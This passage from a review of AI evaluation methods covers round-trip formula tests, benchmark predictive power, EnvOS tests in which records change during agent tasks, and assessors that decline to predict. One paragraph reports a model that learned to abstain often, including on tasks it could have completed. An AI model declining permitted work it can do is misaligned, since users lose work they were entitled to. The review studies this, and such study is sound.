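2. The model describes the formula in English, perhaps as "It was sunny yesterday and is raining today."
3. The evaluator clears the model's context and asks it to turn the description back into a formula.
4. A theorem prover checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.

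In this example, the model might return "p1 and p2", which the prover accepts because repeating p1 adds nothing. Nobody has to write a reference answer or judge the English. Small errors still count. If a formula states that some human doesn't depend on coffee, and the model leaves out "human", a chair could make the new formula true.

Two errors can cancel out, so a model that always writes "or" for "and" and reverses the swap when translating back would pass even though its English was wrong. Karia and colleagues calculate the chance of such a false pass by multiplying the chances of a bad description, a bad translation back and a lucky match. With values of 20%, 20% and 10%, this gives 0.4%. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they aren't when a model makes the same swap consistently.

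The researchers generated about 85,000 distinct expressions in logic and in regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, and tested 17 models. Outside the restricted set of formulas used to tune the prompts, no model preserved the meaning of more than half the logical formulas with over 20 operators. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also made errors on a smaller set of about 400 expressions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are only of historical interest.

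The method for checking whether a benchmark predicts results elsewhere is still useful. Karia and colleagues define the predictive power of benchmark A over benchmark B as

Pr(L1 ≥ L2 on B, given that L1 ≥ L2 on A)

where L1 and L2 are two models. If B agrees with A's order for 80 of 100 pairs of models, the predictive power is 0.8. For unrelated benchmarks without ties, it would be about 0.5. The researchers report that AutoEval strongly predicted how models ranked on other benchmarks of formal language. Its scores had correlations of at least 0.7 with several of them, though the correlation was weaker for one set of first-order logic problems.

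Predictive power depends only on how the benchmarks rank the models. If two models score 90% and 80% on benchmark A but 30% and 20% on benchmark B, the benchmarks agree perfectly by this measure, although both models fail far more often on B.

With an unlimited supply of new instances, the model can't have memorised the answers, the evaluator can run enough trials to detect rare failures, and longer formulas can keep the test difficult as models improve. But all the instances come from one grammar, so a million more would make the estimate of performance on formulas very precise without testing any tasks that involve contracts or deliveries. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers, which is available for logic but not for most office work.

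### Tests in which the world changes

New test instances don't help if they all lack a condition that occurs in use. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing agents in software that changes while they work. In one task, the location of a clinic session changes after the agent reads it but before the agent books the session. In another, an insurer changes a policy's reimbursement limit before the agent approves a claim.

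A failure in such a test may be the fault of the test. The location might change before the agent has seen the old one, for example, or the grader might use the wrong record. Before running any agent, EnvOS therefore checks five things:

- The change happens once, at the right moment, and affects nothing else.
- The information shown to the agent matches the database and the experimental condition.
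- A scripted program can still complete the task after the change.
- Scripts with a deliberate weakness fail in the expected way.
- The grader accepts sound records and rejects corrupted ones.

If EnvOS can't carry out one of these checks, it blocks the test instead of assuming the check passed. A certified test may still go wrong in a particular run, so separate code checks the saved records afterwards.

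The main experiments changed the relevant record in every run and varied only what the agent saw before its final decision:

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the record | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
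| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 followed the link in only one of the 16 clinic runs with a reminder. When shown the current location instead, it succeeded on 13 more bookings and failed on none that had succeeded with the reminder. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for all the study's tests. Sonnet 5's gain was significant only before that correction, and Gemini's was not significant even without it.

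When shown nothing extra, the same model failed on every clinic booking and succeeded on every insurance claim. An evaluator who added "a record changes during the task" to the vocabulary would still have to split the cell, and one who had tested only insurance claims would have wrongly predicted success on every clinic booking. The results differed possibly because the insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which prompted the model to look again.

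The study doesn't measure how much a change lowers success, because its main comparisons include no runs without a change. It also covers only two workflows in artificial software, with one run for each instance and condition. Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 runs, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at about 17%, but that bound applies only to bookings like those tested.

Kadu and colleagues also tested their own grading. An AI agent from outside the project designed 39 corrupted records. EnvOS caught 25 of them and accepted 12 as clean, and it rejected 3 of 16 sound records. The researchers dispute 19 of the agent's expected verdicts, but report the original results. They also found 11 defects while developing the system, seven of them after a faulty version had already scored an agent's run. Evaluators who write tests for unusual conditions should expect similar errors, particularly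 if they don't check for them.

### Declining to predict

An assessor would be safer to use if it could detect tasks outside its coverage and make no prediction for them. Zhou and colleagues list rules for rejecting tasks as a possible use of their method, but their main results score the assessor's predictions on every instance.

Those results show why declining would be useful. An assessor based on word embeddings did well on familiar kinds of tasks but had an AUROC of 0.398 for GPT-4o on new benchmarks. It ranked a random failure above a random success about 60% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The demand-based assessor did much better, but its AUROC still fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for most reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to poor coverage of the possible combinations of demands and expect a better-spread battery to remove it, though they haven't tested this.

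An ordinary random forest doesn't give a warning when a task lies beyond its training data. If the training items stop at level 3 on some scale, none of its trees can separate level 3 from level 5, so it gives both the same estimate when the other ratings are equal. The evaluator could add a simple rule, such as declining to predict whenever fewer than 50 training items have similar demands. That would catch many empty cells, but someone would have to decide what counts as similar.

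The uncertainty of an estimate is another signal of coverage. In the workplace study, the average standard deviation of the ability estimates was between 0.37 and 0.42 for the five strongest dimensions, and between 0.15 and 0.19 for the three weakest. This is probably because most items are at levels 1 and 2, which provide little information about the limits of strong abilities. On a chart of one company's work, Prunty and colleagues also leave most activities unlabelled when they are less than 75% sure which quadrant those activities belong in. But these uncertainties are correct only if the assumed rule for combining demands is correct.

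There is more evidence about AI systems that choose which tasks to decline. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a model that had learned to abstain often. When the researchers forced it to answer everything, it failed on 86% of the tasks it would have declined and 58% of all tasks. If it had declined half of the tasks, its failure rate on the rest would have been 30%. On a set of programming problems, the failure rates were 99% for the tasks that would have been declined and 85% for all tasks.

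Confidence scores can work much less well. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested systems that handle both text and images. Some confidence scores were so close together that even the best threshold, chosen with knowledge of the right answers, made the system decline every question, including the ones it could answer.

An assessor that accepts a task because it has seen others on the same subject could also be badly wrong. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance varied greatly between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, and that success at predicting one field often did not carry over to another. Models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were comparatively unreliable predictors of success.

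None of these three studies tests whether an assessor can recognise its own limits. Such a test would mix covered tasks with tasks from each kind of gap, and report how many the assessor declined and how accurate it was on the rest. Missing features would be the hardest gap to detect. If ringing a patient now and ringing her at four o'clock have the same ratings, an assessor that is given only the ratings has to accept both or decline both, because the difference appears only in the request itself.
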